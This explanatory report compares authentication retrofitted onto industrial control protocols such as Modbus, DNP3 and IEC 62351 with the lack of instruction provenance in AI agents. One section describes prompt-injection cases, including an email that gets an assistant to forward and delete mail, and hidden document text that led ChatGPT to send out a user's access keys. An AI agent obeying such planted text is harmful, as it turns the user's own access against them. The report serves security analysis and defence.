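# Instruction provenance for AI agents, compared with authentication added to industrial control protocols

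## Why can outsiders give orders to industrial controllers and AI agents?

Instruction provenance is reliable knowledge of who issued an instruction and with what authority. Engineers built industrial controllers and AI agents largely without it. An industrial controller is a rugged computer, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers in places like waterworks and substations. Many controllers carry out any correctly formed command that reaches them. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a program interface, and it can act on a sentence that a stranger wrote in a web page or an email.

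Modbus, one of the most widely used protocols for sending commands to industrial controllers, dates from 1979. Engineers have spent more than two decades retrofitting protocols of its generation, adding a way to prove who sent a command to systems already in service. Comparable work on AI agents began only in the 2020s.

### What a controller does

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes industrial control as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank, and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the change. Loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the process and adjust the set points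 from a screen. In widely spread systems, such as pipelines and power grids, a control centre polls the remote sites every few seconds and sends them new set points as needed.

Much of this traffic comes down to reading and writing numbers in a controller's memory. Whoever can write the numbers can run the plant.

### The fields of a Modbus write command

Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) arranges a device's memory in four tables. Commands can only read the two input tables, but they can also write to the other two, which contain coils (single on/off bits) and holding registers (16-bit numbers). The command "Write Single Register" changes one holding register, and the specification's example sets register 2 to the value 3. The whole message takes eight bytes on a serial line.

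| Field | Size | Content in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device address | 1 byte | 1 to 247, or 0 for every device | Picks out the receiver |
| Function code | 1 byte | 06 | "Write one register" |
| Register address | 2 bytes | 00 01 | Register 2 (the count starts at zero) |
| Register value | 2 bytes | 00 03 | The new number |
| Error check | 2 bytes | Computed from the other bytes | Reveals damage in transmission |

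A Modbus serial command has no field that identifies its sender. The only address is the receiver's, and Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS over Serial Line* (2006) states that the master, the station that issues commands, has no address. The error check, the field most easily mistaken for proof of origin, is a checksum that anyone can compute by a published method without a secret, so a forged message passes as easily as a genuine one.

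The receiving device checks the command before acting on it. It confirms that it supports the function code, then that the register exists, then that the value is in the permitted range. The last check cannot fail for this command, because the permitted range is 0000 to FFFF in hexadecimal, which covers every value two bytes can hold. If the checks pass and the write succeeds, the device echoes the request back. Otherwise it returns one of four error codes, none of which means that the sender lacked permission. A write to address 0 goes to every device on the line, and the serial guide requires all of them to accept it.

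### From the serial line to the shared network

This design was reasonable on the equipment of 1979. Modbus-IDA allows only one master on the line at a time, and the other devices transmit only in response to its requests. An engineer could trace a command to its source by following the cable. An intruder would also have had to reach the cable, and someone standing next to the pump would have little need of the protocol to do harm.

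Authenticating commands would also have taken processing power, memory and time. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021) describes field devices that have processors of a few megahertz and sometimes only kilobytes of memory, and that stay in service for many years. On a slow line of 9,600 bits per second, with eleven bits sent for each byte, the eight-byte write takes about 9 milliseconds, and a 16-byte authentication tag would have tripled that. The designers of these protocols put timeliness and availability first, as Makrakis and colleagues note, and most plants kept their control systems separate from other networks. DNP3, a 1990s protocol that connects a central master to remote outstations, relied on the same separation until it gained an authentication scheme. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems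 From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro, 2017) attributes DNP3's early lack of security to the protection that dedicated networks seemed to give.

That isolation was never perfect, since NIST lists radio, telephone and satellite among the usual links to remote sites. Companies removed most of it when they moved control traffic onto ordinary network equipment so that they could see production figures in the office and do maintenance remotely.

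Modbus commands changed little when they moved to TCP/IP. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) keeps the function code and data and puts a seven-byte header in front. The header holds a transaction number for matching replies to requests, a protocol number that is always zero, a length, and an identifier for devices behind a gateway. None of these fields identifies the sender. The client chooses the transaction number and the server copies it back, so the number gives no protection. The guide offers an optional list of permitted network addresses, and a device that uses it closes connections from any other address. This is the nearest thing in the basic protocol to a check on the sender's identity. However, it admits or refuses a whole connection, without distinguishing between reading a temperature and changing a set point, and an intruder who takes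 over a listed machine can connect too.

So the sender could now be any machine able to open a connection to the device. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) states that any device on the network can command any other, and that the receiver will treat the command as legitimate. Some of these devices can be reached from the open internet. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) counted the models that answered a Modbus identification query and found that the most common was the Modicon M221, a PLC. It warns that the lack of authentication leaves such devices open to injected commands.

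This problem remains, although the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* now include a secure version that wraps the same messages in TLS, the protection that web browsers use. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) describes Modbus over TCP as unencrypted and unauthenticated. In February 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk quoted the US cybersecurity agency CISA as finding that many operators still use insecure legacy protocols.

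### What proof of a command would involve

According to NIST, many industrial protocols have no authentication at any level, so an attacker can spoof, modify or replay data. Each of these failures has a different remedy, and the same terms apply equally to AI agents.

A controller might receive a command to set register 2 to 3. Authentication establishes who sent it, and integrity means that nobody changed the 3 to a 300 on the way. Authorisation means that the sender is allowed to give that command. A technician's genuine laptop, for example, may not be allowed to change a chemical dose. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading the command. Freshness means that the command is new. Without it, an attacker can record a genuine order to open a breaker and send it again a week later, which engineers call a replay. The replayed order passes the authentication and integrity checks because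 it originally came from the control centre and nobody has altered it. Command authentication, which Modbus lacked, is a check by the receiver that a command came from a permitted sender and arrived unaltered.

Signing a message attaches a tag that an outsider cannot produce. The message stays readable, unlike with encryption, which scrambles it so that only someone with the right key can read it. One kind of tag, the message authentication code (MAC), takes less computation than the other, the digital signature. For a MAC, the sender and receiver share a secret key *k*. The sender computes *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the message *m* and transmits both *m* and *t*. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the tags, which no longer match if even one bit of *m* has changed. Because both parties hold *k*, either could have made the tag, so it cannot prove to a third party which of them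 did. A digital signature can, because the sender signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

Neither kind of tag hides the message. Nor does a tag alone stop a replay, since an old message still matches its tag. Designers therefore include a value that changes, such as a counter *n*, and compute *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*, *n*). The receiver refuses any *n* it has already accepted. Encryption alone may not prevent tampering. With some common ciphers, an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip chosen bits in it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without detecting the change. Control engineers usually care more about the tag than about encryption, since a pump's setting is seldom secret. According to NIST, operators of these systems typically put safety first and rank integrity and availability above confidentiality.

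### How a stranger's sentence becomes an agent's instruction

A language model's only input is a sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words, each represented by a number. The full sequence that the model processes before producing its next output is called the context, and an ordinary program rebuilds it for every step the agent takes. The context typically begins with the system text, in which the developer describes the agent's job and the tools available. The user's request follows. As the agent works, the program appends each action the model outputs and whatever the tool returns, such as the body of an email, a web page or the contents of a file. Role labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and how much they affect the model's output depends on its training.

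From this sequence, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, p(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The developer's rules and the stranger's email are both part of *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, so both can affect the result, and no separate input records who wrote which part. The model generates its output one token at a time. When that output is a tool call, the surrounding program executes it with the user's account and permissions.

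Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contains a request addressed to the assistant. Because the model has been trained to carry out requests, its most likely continuation may be a tool call that does what the stranger asked. This is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gives an example in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security. An email assistant receives a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outsider and then delete them, and it complies. A later post, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), describes a demonstration by a researcher named Bargury. The user asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, but a shared document contained text that a human reader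 would hardly notice. ChatGPT searched the user's files for access keys instead, and the keys ended up on an outside server.

The attacker in these cases needs no password. They have no authority themselves but steer an agent that does, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The program that executes the tool call may well check it, but the basic checks, like those of a Modbus device, cover whether the tool exists and whether the arguments have the right form. A call that a stranger prompted passes both. Some products add permission rules or ask the user to confirm, and these measures do address whether the call is authorized.

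CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency team, compares the agent's mistake to that of a secretary whose chief executive forwarded a phishing email with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to judge whether the email was genuine, but the secretary did what it demanded. An agent faces the same ambiguity with every document it opens, and filters give limited help because almost any English sentence could be an instruction to a model. A trust boundary is the point in a system where input from a less trusted source must be checked before it can have an effect. In an agent, that boundary lies within the context, between one sentence and the next.

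### Schneier's argument about data and control

Schneier traces the fault to the telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T's system used a 2,600-hertz tone as a control signal and carried it on the same channel as callers' voices. John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced this tone, and people who knew the trick made free calls from pay phones. AT&T could block particular tricks by changing the tones, making them more complex or trying to keep them secret, but this class of attack remained possible until the company redesigned the switches. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, carried control commands on a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switches by playing tones into the phone.

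He finds the same mixture of data and commands behind many later computer weaknesses, including SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Prepared statements reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer fixes the structure of the command first, and the database then inserts the user's text purely as a value. As of December 2025, CERT.at had not seen an equivalent for language models.

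Schneier thinks the problem is harder for models because mixing data and instructions is part of what makes them useful. A telephone switch doesn't need to understand the conversation, but an assistant that reads "the meeting has moved to Thursday" is useful only if those words change what it does next. He writes that models modify themselves in response to their input, which is imprecise because the parameters learned in training stay fixed while the model reads the mail. His argument requires only that data should influence the agent's behaviour, as it must for most jobs people give to agents. He expects piecemeal defences for now, but allows that a researcher may someday find a way to separate data from instructions.

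A reader of the essay objected that human assistants can be tricked too, and that employers trust them anyway. Schneier replied that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. People have thousands of years of experience with the errors of human assistants and very little with those of AI. That seems right, and the kind of mistake also affects how far it spreads. The secretary misread only one email, but a phrasing that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others.

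Few sources compare industrial control protocols with AI agents directly. Schneier's comparison is with telephones, and CERT.at's examples come mostly from databases, browsers and office software. Most of the comparison in this report therefore draws on two separate literatures, one by people who secure industrial plants and one by people who build and attack language models. Many of the parallels are inferences that neither group has drawn.

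Modbus separates commands from data. The function code has its own byte, so a device never treats a register value as a command. The basic protocol has no way to prove who sent a command, but a tag on each command can provide that proof. An AI agent lacks both proof of the sender and a separation between commands and data. Even if its owner signed every request, a stranger's unsigned email would still be in the context, and the model would still read it.

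## How was authentication added to industrial protocols that had none?

Plants could not simply replace controllers that accepted commands from any sender, because much of this equipment has a working life of 20 to 50 years, according to *YASIR* (Tsang and Smith, 2008). Engineers therefore added authentication by extending the protocol's own messages, running the old messages through a secured connection, putting a separate device on the wire in front of the controller, or moving to a newer protocol with security in its design. The choice determines where a device checks the command, and an intruder who gains access beyond that point can still issue commands.

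### A challenge inside the protocol: DNP3 Secure Authentication

The group that maintains DNP3 built authentication into the protocol itself. The first design dates from 2007, and the fullest public account is *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011), which the engineering body IEEE included in its 2012 edition of the DNP3 standard. It protects against forged, altered and replayed messages. It encrypts only the keys the two ends exchange, so anyone monitoring the connection can still read the commands.

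The designers put the proof of origin in a tag inside the DNP3 message itself so that it would stay with the message across different kinds of link. A command can leave the control centre over an IP network and reach the outstation by radio or serial cable, through converters that only pass it on.

Suppose that an operator wants to open a breaker.

1. The master sends the command. The outstation recognises it as critical and holds it without acting.
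2. The outstation returns a challenge, which contains fresh random data, a sequence number and the name of the MAC algorithm to use.
3. The master computes a MAC over the challenge and the command with a key that both ends share, and sends the result.
4. The outstation repeats the computation. If the two MACs match, it opens the breaker. If they differ, it behaves as if the command had never arrived.

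*Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017) describes the exchange formally. In simplified notation, the reply is *t* = MAC(*K*, *c*, *m*), where *K* is the current key for commands, *c* is the entire challenge and *m* is the command. Because the receiver chooses the random part of *c*, a recorded reply can't be reused, and the outstation needs no accurate clock to reject it.

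Only some commands require authentication. The Electric Power Research Institute's *DNP3 (IEEE Std 1815) Secure Authentication Implementation and Migration Guide* (2014), written for utilities, reproduces the standard's list of these commands. An outstation must challenge any attempt to write data, operate a control, restart the device, change its configuration or handle its files. It may answer a request to read data without a challenge, which saves bandwidth but lets anyone on the line poll the device. The master can challenge the outstation's reports in the same way, using a separate key for that direction. If the utility leaves that option off, an intruder can still send the operator false readings.

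An outstation with authentication switched on will not carry out commands from an old master that lacks it. According to EPRI, the outstation sends a challenge, the master does not recognise the message, and the outstation times out. The two can still exchange data that the outstation does not treat as critical. A utility can therefore upgrade one end of a link first, though it loses remote control of that site until it upgrades the other. The standard has authentication on by default, but it also requires every device to have an off setting that nobody can change remotely.

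### What the check costs on a slow line

Many outstations are connected by slow lines. At 1,200 bits per second, with ten bits sent for each byte (eight data bits, a start bit and a stop bit), a 16-byte MAC takes 16 × 10 / 1,200 = 0.133 seconds to send.

The challenge and the reply are complete messages with their own addresses, headers and checksums. If each is 40 bytes, with the MAC included in the reply, the extra round trip takes 80 × 10 / 1,200 = 0.67 seconds, plus any time a radio needs to switch between receiving and sending. Operators often work a breaker in two steps, selecting it and then operating it, to guard against mistakes. The outstation challenges both steps, which brings the delay to 1.3 seconds. According to the standard, engineers may have to lengthen the time limit between the two steps.

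A shorter tag helps a little. On serial lines the standard allows an 8-byte tag, which cuts the delay from the MAC in half, to 67 milliseconds. But the standard recommends using the longest practical tag.

What the standard calls aggressive mode saves more, because the master sends the command and its MAC in a single message. The master computes the MAC from the last challenge it received, a sequence number one higher than before, and the new command. The outstation checks the MAC and the sequence number, which rules out replays. The outstation still supplies the random data, and the two ends must complete one full challenge and reply after every change of session keys before using this mode. On the 1,200-bit-per-second line, aggressive mode still adds the 0.13 seconds for the MAC and about the same again for the sequence number, user number and headers. EPRI recommends it because working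 without it uses much more bandwidth for perhaps slightly better protection against replays.

### Session keys and update keys

Much of the standard deals with keys, because a MAC proves only that the sender held the key. The master and outstation use one session key for commands and another for reports, and by default the master replaces both every 15 minutes or every 1,000 messages. To replace them, the master asks the outstation for the state of its keys, and the outstation answers with fresh random data. The master encrypts the new session keys and that answer with a longer-lived key called the update key. The outstation decrypts the message and compares the returned answer with the one it sent. If they match, it adopts the new keys and confirms with a MAC.

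An attacker who steals a session key can forge messages only until the key changes. Frequent changes also make short MAC tags acceptable, because an attacker has little time to try many guesses against one key. The standard advises against going more than 30 minutes between changes without lengthening the tags.

The update key lasts for months or years, and by default someone installs it by hand at both ends. The simplest option is to use the same update key everywhere. EPRI calls this the most vulnerable option, because an intruder who extracts the key from one outstation gains access to the entire network. Using a different key for each outstation limits the damage to one site. But the master holds all the keys, and when an employee with access to them leaves, someone has to visit every site to replace them. EPRI considers a leak more likely to come from a departing employee than from an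 attacker who cracks the keys on the link.

### From version 2 to version 6

EPRI counts two released versions of DNP3 Secure Authentication, version 2 in the 2010 IEEE standard and version 5 in the 2012 edition. With version 2, staff had to install keys by hand. Version 5 added a central authority that can send new update keys to the outstations through the master. In the less demanding form, the authority and each outstation share a secret key. In the public-key form, each outstation holds the authority's public key, which an intruder cannot use to impersonate the authority.

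Version 5 also raised the minimum tag length from four bytes to eight and made a stronger hash function the default. It changed how sequence numbers are counted, because outstations can send reports without waiting for a request and version 2 did not cover every case in which messages cross on the line. Because of this change, version 2 and version 5 devices sometimes reject each other's genuine messages. EPRI advises utilities to buy masters that support both versions and to choose one version for each outstation.

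Version 5's most ambitious feature was its attempt to identify the person behind a command. Each user at the control centre could have a number, a role and an update key. An outstation could then refuse a breaker command from a user who had only viewing rights, and log who had sent it.

Authenticating individual users in DNP3 would have come close to instruction provenance, but it fell short because the master could impersonate any of its users without their knowledge. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019), a blog post by the chair of the task force working on the next version, explains that the master must hold a user's key to open a session for that user. The outstation could therefore authenticate the master but not the user behind it. For the same reason, nobody could use the log to settle a dispute about who gave an order. That would take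 a digital signature from a key that the master does not control. Most device makers had never built the feature, and the DNP Technical Committee declared it obsolete in February 2019.

The task force's 2019 plan for version 6 drops individual users and ties each update key to the link between one master and one outstation. It also moves authentication into a separate layer that other protocols could use, gives new devices a secure way to join the system, and manages update keys without sending them over the line or revealing them to any person.

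In all these versions, the outstation checks the command just before acting on it, which leaves no stretch of cable unprotected. The check confirms that a holder of the key sent the command recently and that nobody altered it. But an intruder who controls the master can still send any command the master could, with a valid MAC.

### Old messages in a secured connection: Modbus/TCP Security and IEC 62351-3

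In 2018, the Modbus Organization specified Modbus/TCP Security, which leaves Modbus messages unchanged and relies on TLS to prove where they came from.

Before the first command, the client and the controller each present a certificate, which is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device or person. Each end then proves that it holds the matching private key. They agree on fresh session keys, and TLS then attaches a tag to every block of data. The tag depends on the session keys, the data and a running count of blocks, so forged, altered or replayed blocks fail the check. The certificates, the authorities that issue them and the procedures around them make up a public key infrastructure (PKI), which someone at the plant must now run.

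The client's certificate can also include a role, such as operator or viewer. The controller compares the role with the function code in each request, so it can let a viewer read a register but refuse that viewer's "Write Single Register" request. The older list of permitted network addresses could not make that distinction. The specification leaves the rules for each role to manufacturers and operators.

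IEC 62351-3, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's series on power system security, sets out how electricity companies' protocols should use TLS. The requirements that EPRI listed in 2014 show how a plant's needs differ from a website's. By default, a device checks every 12 hours whether the authority has revoked a certificate, and closes the connection if it has. An expired certificate does not close the connection, presumably because an operator who forgot to renew one could otherwise lose control of a substation. The version current in 2014 also allowed TLS to authenticate messages without encrypting them, which let engineers keep using test equipment that reads the traffic.

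TLS needs an IP network, so it cannot protect a plain serial line. Large certificates would also be slow to send over such a line. IEC 62351-3 requires devices to handle certificates of up to 8,192 bytes, and one that size would take 68 seconds to send at 1,200 bits per second. Even on faster networks, TLS can require more computation than an old controller can handle. Wagner, Rothaug and colleagues (2023), in *Retrofitting Integrity Protection into Unused Header Fields of Legacy Industrial Protocols*, note that hardware limits often rule out TLS even where an operator can update the software.

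TLS secures the connection between two devices, but EPRI points out that rogue software on either device could exploit the trust placed in the device as a whole. The proof of origin also lasts only as long as the connection. If a gateway removes the TLS layer and passes a Modbus command down a serial line, the controller receives the same eight bytes it would have received in 1979, with nothing to show who sent them. DNP3 over TCP can combine TLS with DNP3's own authentication, and its standard requires both where a utility wants confidentiality.

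### Boxes on the wire: AGA 12 and YASIR

In the early 2000s most controllers could run neither of these protections. Wright, Kinast and McCarty (2004), in *Low-Latency Cryptographic Protection for SCADA Communications*, counted more than 150 widely deployed protocols for remote monitoring and control, and knew of none with a strong defence against forged traffic. The American Gas Association was preparing a standard that left the old equipment unchanged and added a small cryptographic box at each end of the serial line. It published the first part as AGA Report No. 12, *Cryptographic Protection of SCADA Communications* (2006). In this design, which engineers call a bump in the wire, the sender's box protects each message, and the receiver's box checks it and passes the original on to the controller.

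The obvious design is for the receiver's box to hold each message until the MAC arrives at the end, check the MAC, and then forward the message. The box then needs as long to forward the message as it took to receive it, because the lines on both sides run at the same speed. Tsang and Smith calculated that if both boxes hold messages back at 9,600 bits per second, a typical 20-byte message arrives about 40 milliseconds late and a 250-byte message about half a second late.

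Wright and colleagues avoided the wait by using the checksum that old controllers already verify. The sender's box encrypts the message in 16-byte blocks, and each block's encryption depends on the message's sequence number and the block's position. The receiver's box decrypts each block and forwards it at once. If an attacker has altered a block or moved one from another message, it decrypts to random bits that the attacker cannot control, so the checksum almost always fails and the controller discards the message.

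Each attempt has at most a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing a 16-bit checksum. The box also checks a MAC, but only after forwarding the message, so this check can raise an alarm but cannot stop the command. Wright and colleagues relied on the slow line to limit the number of attempts. At 1,200 bits per second, 65,536 attempts of 50 bytes each would take about seven and a half hours, and nearly every one would leave an error in the log. At 19,200 bits per second, the top of the range they designed for, the same number would take less than half an hour.

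Tsang and Smith considered those odds too generous to the attacker. Their design, YASIR, holds back only the end of the message. The sender's box passes the message along and adds a 12-byte MAC. The receiver's box relays each byte to the controller with a delay of 14 byte times, enough for the whole MAC to arrive before the final byte goes out. The box sends that final byte if the MAC is right. Otherwise it sends a different byte, chosen so that the checksum fails and the controller discards the message. The sender's box adds up to four byte times, so the total delay is at most 18 byte times, however long the message. A counter in the MAC computation stops replays.

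All the figures below assume ten bits per byte.

| Source of delay | Bytes | At 1,200 bit/s | At 9,600 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-byte MAC | 8 | 67 ms | 8 ms |
| 16-byte MAC | 16 | 133 ms | 17 ms |
| YASIR, both boxes | 18 | 150 ms | 19 ms |
| AGA 12 low-latency mode, both boxes | 32 | 267 ms | 33 ms |
| DNP3 challenge and reply of 40 bytes each | 80 | 667 ms | 83 ms |
| Holding back a 250-byte message at one box | 250 | 2,083 ms | 260 ms |

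YASIR's delay of 18 byte times can still be too long for urgent messages between protective devices within a substation, for which Tsang and Smith cite a limit of 10 milliseconds. With that delay, a 20-byte message meets the limit only on a line that runs at about 38,000 bits per second or faster. Solomakhin (2010), in *Predictive YASIR*, later cut the delay by about 15 percent in simulation, using a box that predicts the rest of a message and sends part of it early.

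The delays also add up when a master polls its sites in turn. Hadley, Huston and Edgar (2007), in *AGA-12, Part 2 Performance Test Results*, tested boxes from two vendors at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under conditions typical of the electricity industry. Every box added delay, and the effect was greatest on slow lines with frequent polling. Gas companies, for which the association wrote the standard, typically poll a site every 60 to 90 seconds, whereas electricity companies commonly make several requests every 2 to 4 seconds. With ten sites on a 1,200-bit line, the low-latency mode would add about 0.27 seconds to each request and each response, or 5.3 seconds per round. Gas companies could tolerate that delay, but electricity companies could not, because it is longer than their whole 2 to 4 second polling cycle.

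Modbus was affected more than DNP3 in these tests, which Hadley and colleagues link to Modbus's dependence on timing. A Modbus device on a serial line recognises the end of a message by a silence of 3.5 byte times, so a box that changes the spacing between bytes can interfere with how the device reads the message.

Wagner and colleagues fit a message authentication code (MAC) into Modbus over TCP messages without adding any bytes. They reuse space in the header from a field that always contains zero, an identifier that many networks do not need, and a transaction number that is longer than necessary. Together these provide up to 36 bits. Their software can run on the controller or in a separate box, which restores the original header before forwarding the message. A random guess at a 36-bit MAC succeeds about once in 69 billion attempts, far less often than a guess at a 16-bit checksum.

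When a separate box authenticates messages, the cable between the box and the controller stays unprotected. In *All About Eve*, Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron (2019) consider this a particular concern for electricity distribution, where the equipment often stands in unattended roadside cabinets. Someone who opens the cabinet can unplug that cable from the outstation, connect another device and, in some circumstances, gain direct access to the control centre. The three, who work for a utility and a manufacturer of such boxes, recommend moving the protection into the outstation itself.

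### Gateways that speak for old equipment

A gateway takes in one message and sends out another on behalf of the equipment behind it, often in a different protocol. EPRI describes two ways to combine a gateway with DNP3 authentication. In the first, the master supports authentication and the outstation does not. The gateway requires a valid MAC for every critical command before forwarding it. This protects the old outstation, but not against attacks from its own side of the gateway.

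The reverse arrangement is weaker because when an old master sends commands through a gateway to a newer outstation, the gateway cannot check them. According to EPRI, the gateway must assume the commands are genuine and always forward them with a valid MAC of its own. The outstation can then verify that the gateway sent a command, but not who originally issued it. Similarly, when an AI agent uses its owner's credentials to act on a stranger's email, the receiving system can verify the credentials but not who gave the instruction.

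### Starting again with OPC UA

A plant may be able to avoid retrofitting by buying new equipment that uses a protocol with built-in security, such as OPC UA. Machines from different makers use OPC UA to exchange data and commands. The OPC Foundation, an industry group, developed it in the 2000s and included security in the specification from the start.

The client program and the server each have a certificate and a list of the certificates they accept. They open a channel by exchanging random values in signed and encrypted messages, and derive session keys from those values. After that, every message carries a MAC and a sequence number. Encrypting these messages is optional. The user then identifies themselves over the channel, for example with a password or a personal certificate, and the server can check that user's rights before it changes a value or runs a function.

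OPC UA thus authenticates the program and the person separately. Version 5 of DNP3's scheme tried to do this with shared keys and failed. An intruder who takes over the OPC UA client program can still misuse the session of anyone logged in through it. OPC UA also lets a plant choose a mode with no message security, in which messages carry no MAC.

The main obstacle is the equipment already in place. Wagner and colleagues write that established plants often cannot move to secure protocols because they would have to change hardware, they need to keep running, and they face the cost and risk of breaking a working system. Many plants instead put an OPC UA server in front of their old controllers. The server authenticates the user, but its connection to the controllers still uses Modbus or a similar protocol.

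### Three milliseconds to open a breaker

Some messages within a substation are too urgent for any of these exchanges. When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it sends a GOOSE message over the local Ethernet network, and the devices that control the breakers open them. The IEC's substation standards allow about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent of these messages to pass from one device's software to another's. A challenge or a TLS connection also requires two devices to exchange messages, whereas GOOSE goes from one sender to many receivers at once and gets no reply.

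A digital signature seems ideal for this because any number of receivers can check it and none can forge it. The first version of IEC 62351-6, from 2007, specified signatures made with RSA, a widely used public-key method.

The difficulty was the time needed to compute the signature, not its length. A 128-byte signature takes about 10 microseconds to send on a 100-megabit-per-second Ethernet network. But making a 1,024-bit RSA signature takes roughly 1,500 multiplications of very large numbers, and a 32-bit processor has to build each of those from about 2,000 small ones. At 100 megahertz, with three or four clock cycles for each small multiplication, the total is around 100 milliseconds. A standard shortcut reduces it to about 25 milliseconds, still eight times the entire allowance. A MAC on a 200-byte message would take the same processor about 0.2 milliseconds at each end. These are rough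 estimates, but they agree with EPRI's remark that shared-key methods often need hundreds of times less processing power than public-key ones.

Sampled Values, another kind of substation message, leaves even less time. These messages carry measurements of current and voltage, and are commonly sent 80 times per grid cycle. At 50 cycles per second, that is 4,000 messages a second, or one every 0.25 milliseconds.

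In October 2020, the IEC issued IEC 62351-6 as a full international standard (IEC, 2020). The new edition authenticates GOOSE and Sampled Values messages with MACs, using a key shared by all the devices in a group, and has receivers check for replayed messages. A key server verifies each device's certificate before giving it the group key, and replaces the key from time to time. Public-key cryptography therefore still establishes which devices belong to the group, but it does so in advance, so it does not delay commands to breakers. According to the IEC, these measures take effect only once the standards for the individual protocols adopt them.

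The group key solves the timing problem, but it doesn't identify which member sent a message, because all members hold the same key. A breaker's controller can verify only that an order to open came from some member of the group and that nobody outside the group altered it. An intruder who takes over a single relay can therefore send such orders in the name of any other relay in the group.

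## Did the added authentication prove secure when examined?

The first published security analysis of the whole DNP3 Secure Authentication version 5 design appeared in 2017, five years after the design became a standard. In it, Cremers and colleagues at the University of Oxford proved that the design meets the standard's security goals. Their proof assumes that device makers implement the design correctly and that the master's software has not been compromised. Most of the problems that other researchers found in DNP3 occur where those assumptions do not hold.

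### The proof for DNP3 version 5

Version 5 is hard to analyse because its parts depend on one another. One exchange authenticates commands, another replaces the session keys, and a third replaces the longer-lived update keys, using either a shared secret or public keys. Each exchange relies on keys that another delivered, and the two kinds of key replacement share a counter. An attacker might therefore be able to reuse a message from one exchange in another, and checking each exchange separately would not reveal this. Earlier researchers had studied only the exchange that authenticates commands. Cremers and colleagues modelled all three together, and their 2018 journal version added the public-key method, which made the model about a third larger.

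They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol written as a set of rules. Each rule specifies what a device must have received, what it sends in return and what it stores. Clark and Chothia explain in *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols* that the attacker in such a model controls the entire network and can read, block, delay, alter or invent any message, but cannot break the cryptography. To test the claim that an attacker never learns a certain key, Tamarin assumes that the attacker has it and works backwards through the rules, looking for a sequence of events that could have revealed it. If there is none, the claim holds. The DNP3 analysis covered any number of sessions and key changes, which no test of a real device could do.

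The main goal for commands is what Clark and Chothia call injective agreement. Let *S*(*m*) be the number of times the master has sent command *m* to an outstation, and *A*(*m*) the number of times the outstation has accepted *m* as coming from that master. Injective agreement requires that, at every moment,

*A*(*m*) ≤ *S*(*m*).

A forged or altered command would break this rule because the outstation would accept something the master never sent, making *A* = 1 and *S* = 0. A replay would also break it, making *A* = 2 and *S* = 1. The rule allows *A* to be smaller than *S* because an attacker who controls the network can always stop a message from arriving.

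Cremers and colleagues proved that version 5 keeps its keys secret and protects commands against forgery, alteration and replay. They also showed that an attack claimed in an earlier analysis does not work against the standard as written.

The proof applies to a model of the standard, which the researchers had to build by hand from a long document written mostly in prose. They told the journal's reviewers that this step "remains tricky". The model also assumes that someone delivers the first keys securely, for example on a USB stick. It leaves out denial of service, which version 5 has no provisions against. An attacker who cannot forge an order to open a breaker may still be able to block a genuine one.

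The DNP Technical Committee had already found faults in version 5. In May 2016 Cunningham, the secretary of the DNP Users Group, announced a bulletin on deficiencies and vulnerabilities that "must be corrected". Device makers could fix some of them at once without losing compatibility, but others needed new kinds of message and had to wait for a later version. The bulletin is available only to members, but WITS, a body that sets standards for DNP3 telemetry equipment, says it covers both vulnerabilities and problems in getting devices to work together. Neither notice mentions forged commands, so the bulletin and the proof may well both be right. WITS equipment was still using version 2 at the time, which had known flaws that could let an attacker interrupt service.

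### Parsing a message before checking its sender

Crain and Bratus (2015) argue in *Bolt-On Security Extensions for Industrial Control System Protocols* that version 5 makes parsing more dangerous. Parsing is how a real outstation works out where each field begins in the string of bytes it receives. A Tamarin model leaves this step out, because the receiver in the model can always pick out the fields of a message. Their review grew out of work to add version 5 to an existing open-source DNP3 program.

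A DNP3 message has a function code, such as "read" or "write", followed by any number of data objects. Each object has a header giving its type and quantity, and the receiver must parse each header to find the next. IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol with a similar purpose, is more rigid because the function code alone determines what kind of data follows. DNP3's flexibility makes it easy for a programmer to trust a length or count that an attacker has falsified. The program may then read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory, which can crash it or let the attacker take control.

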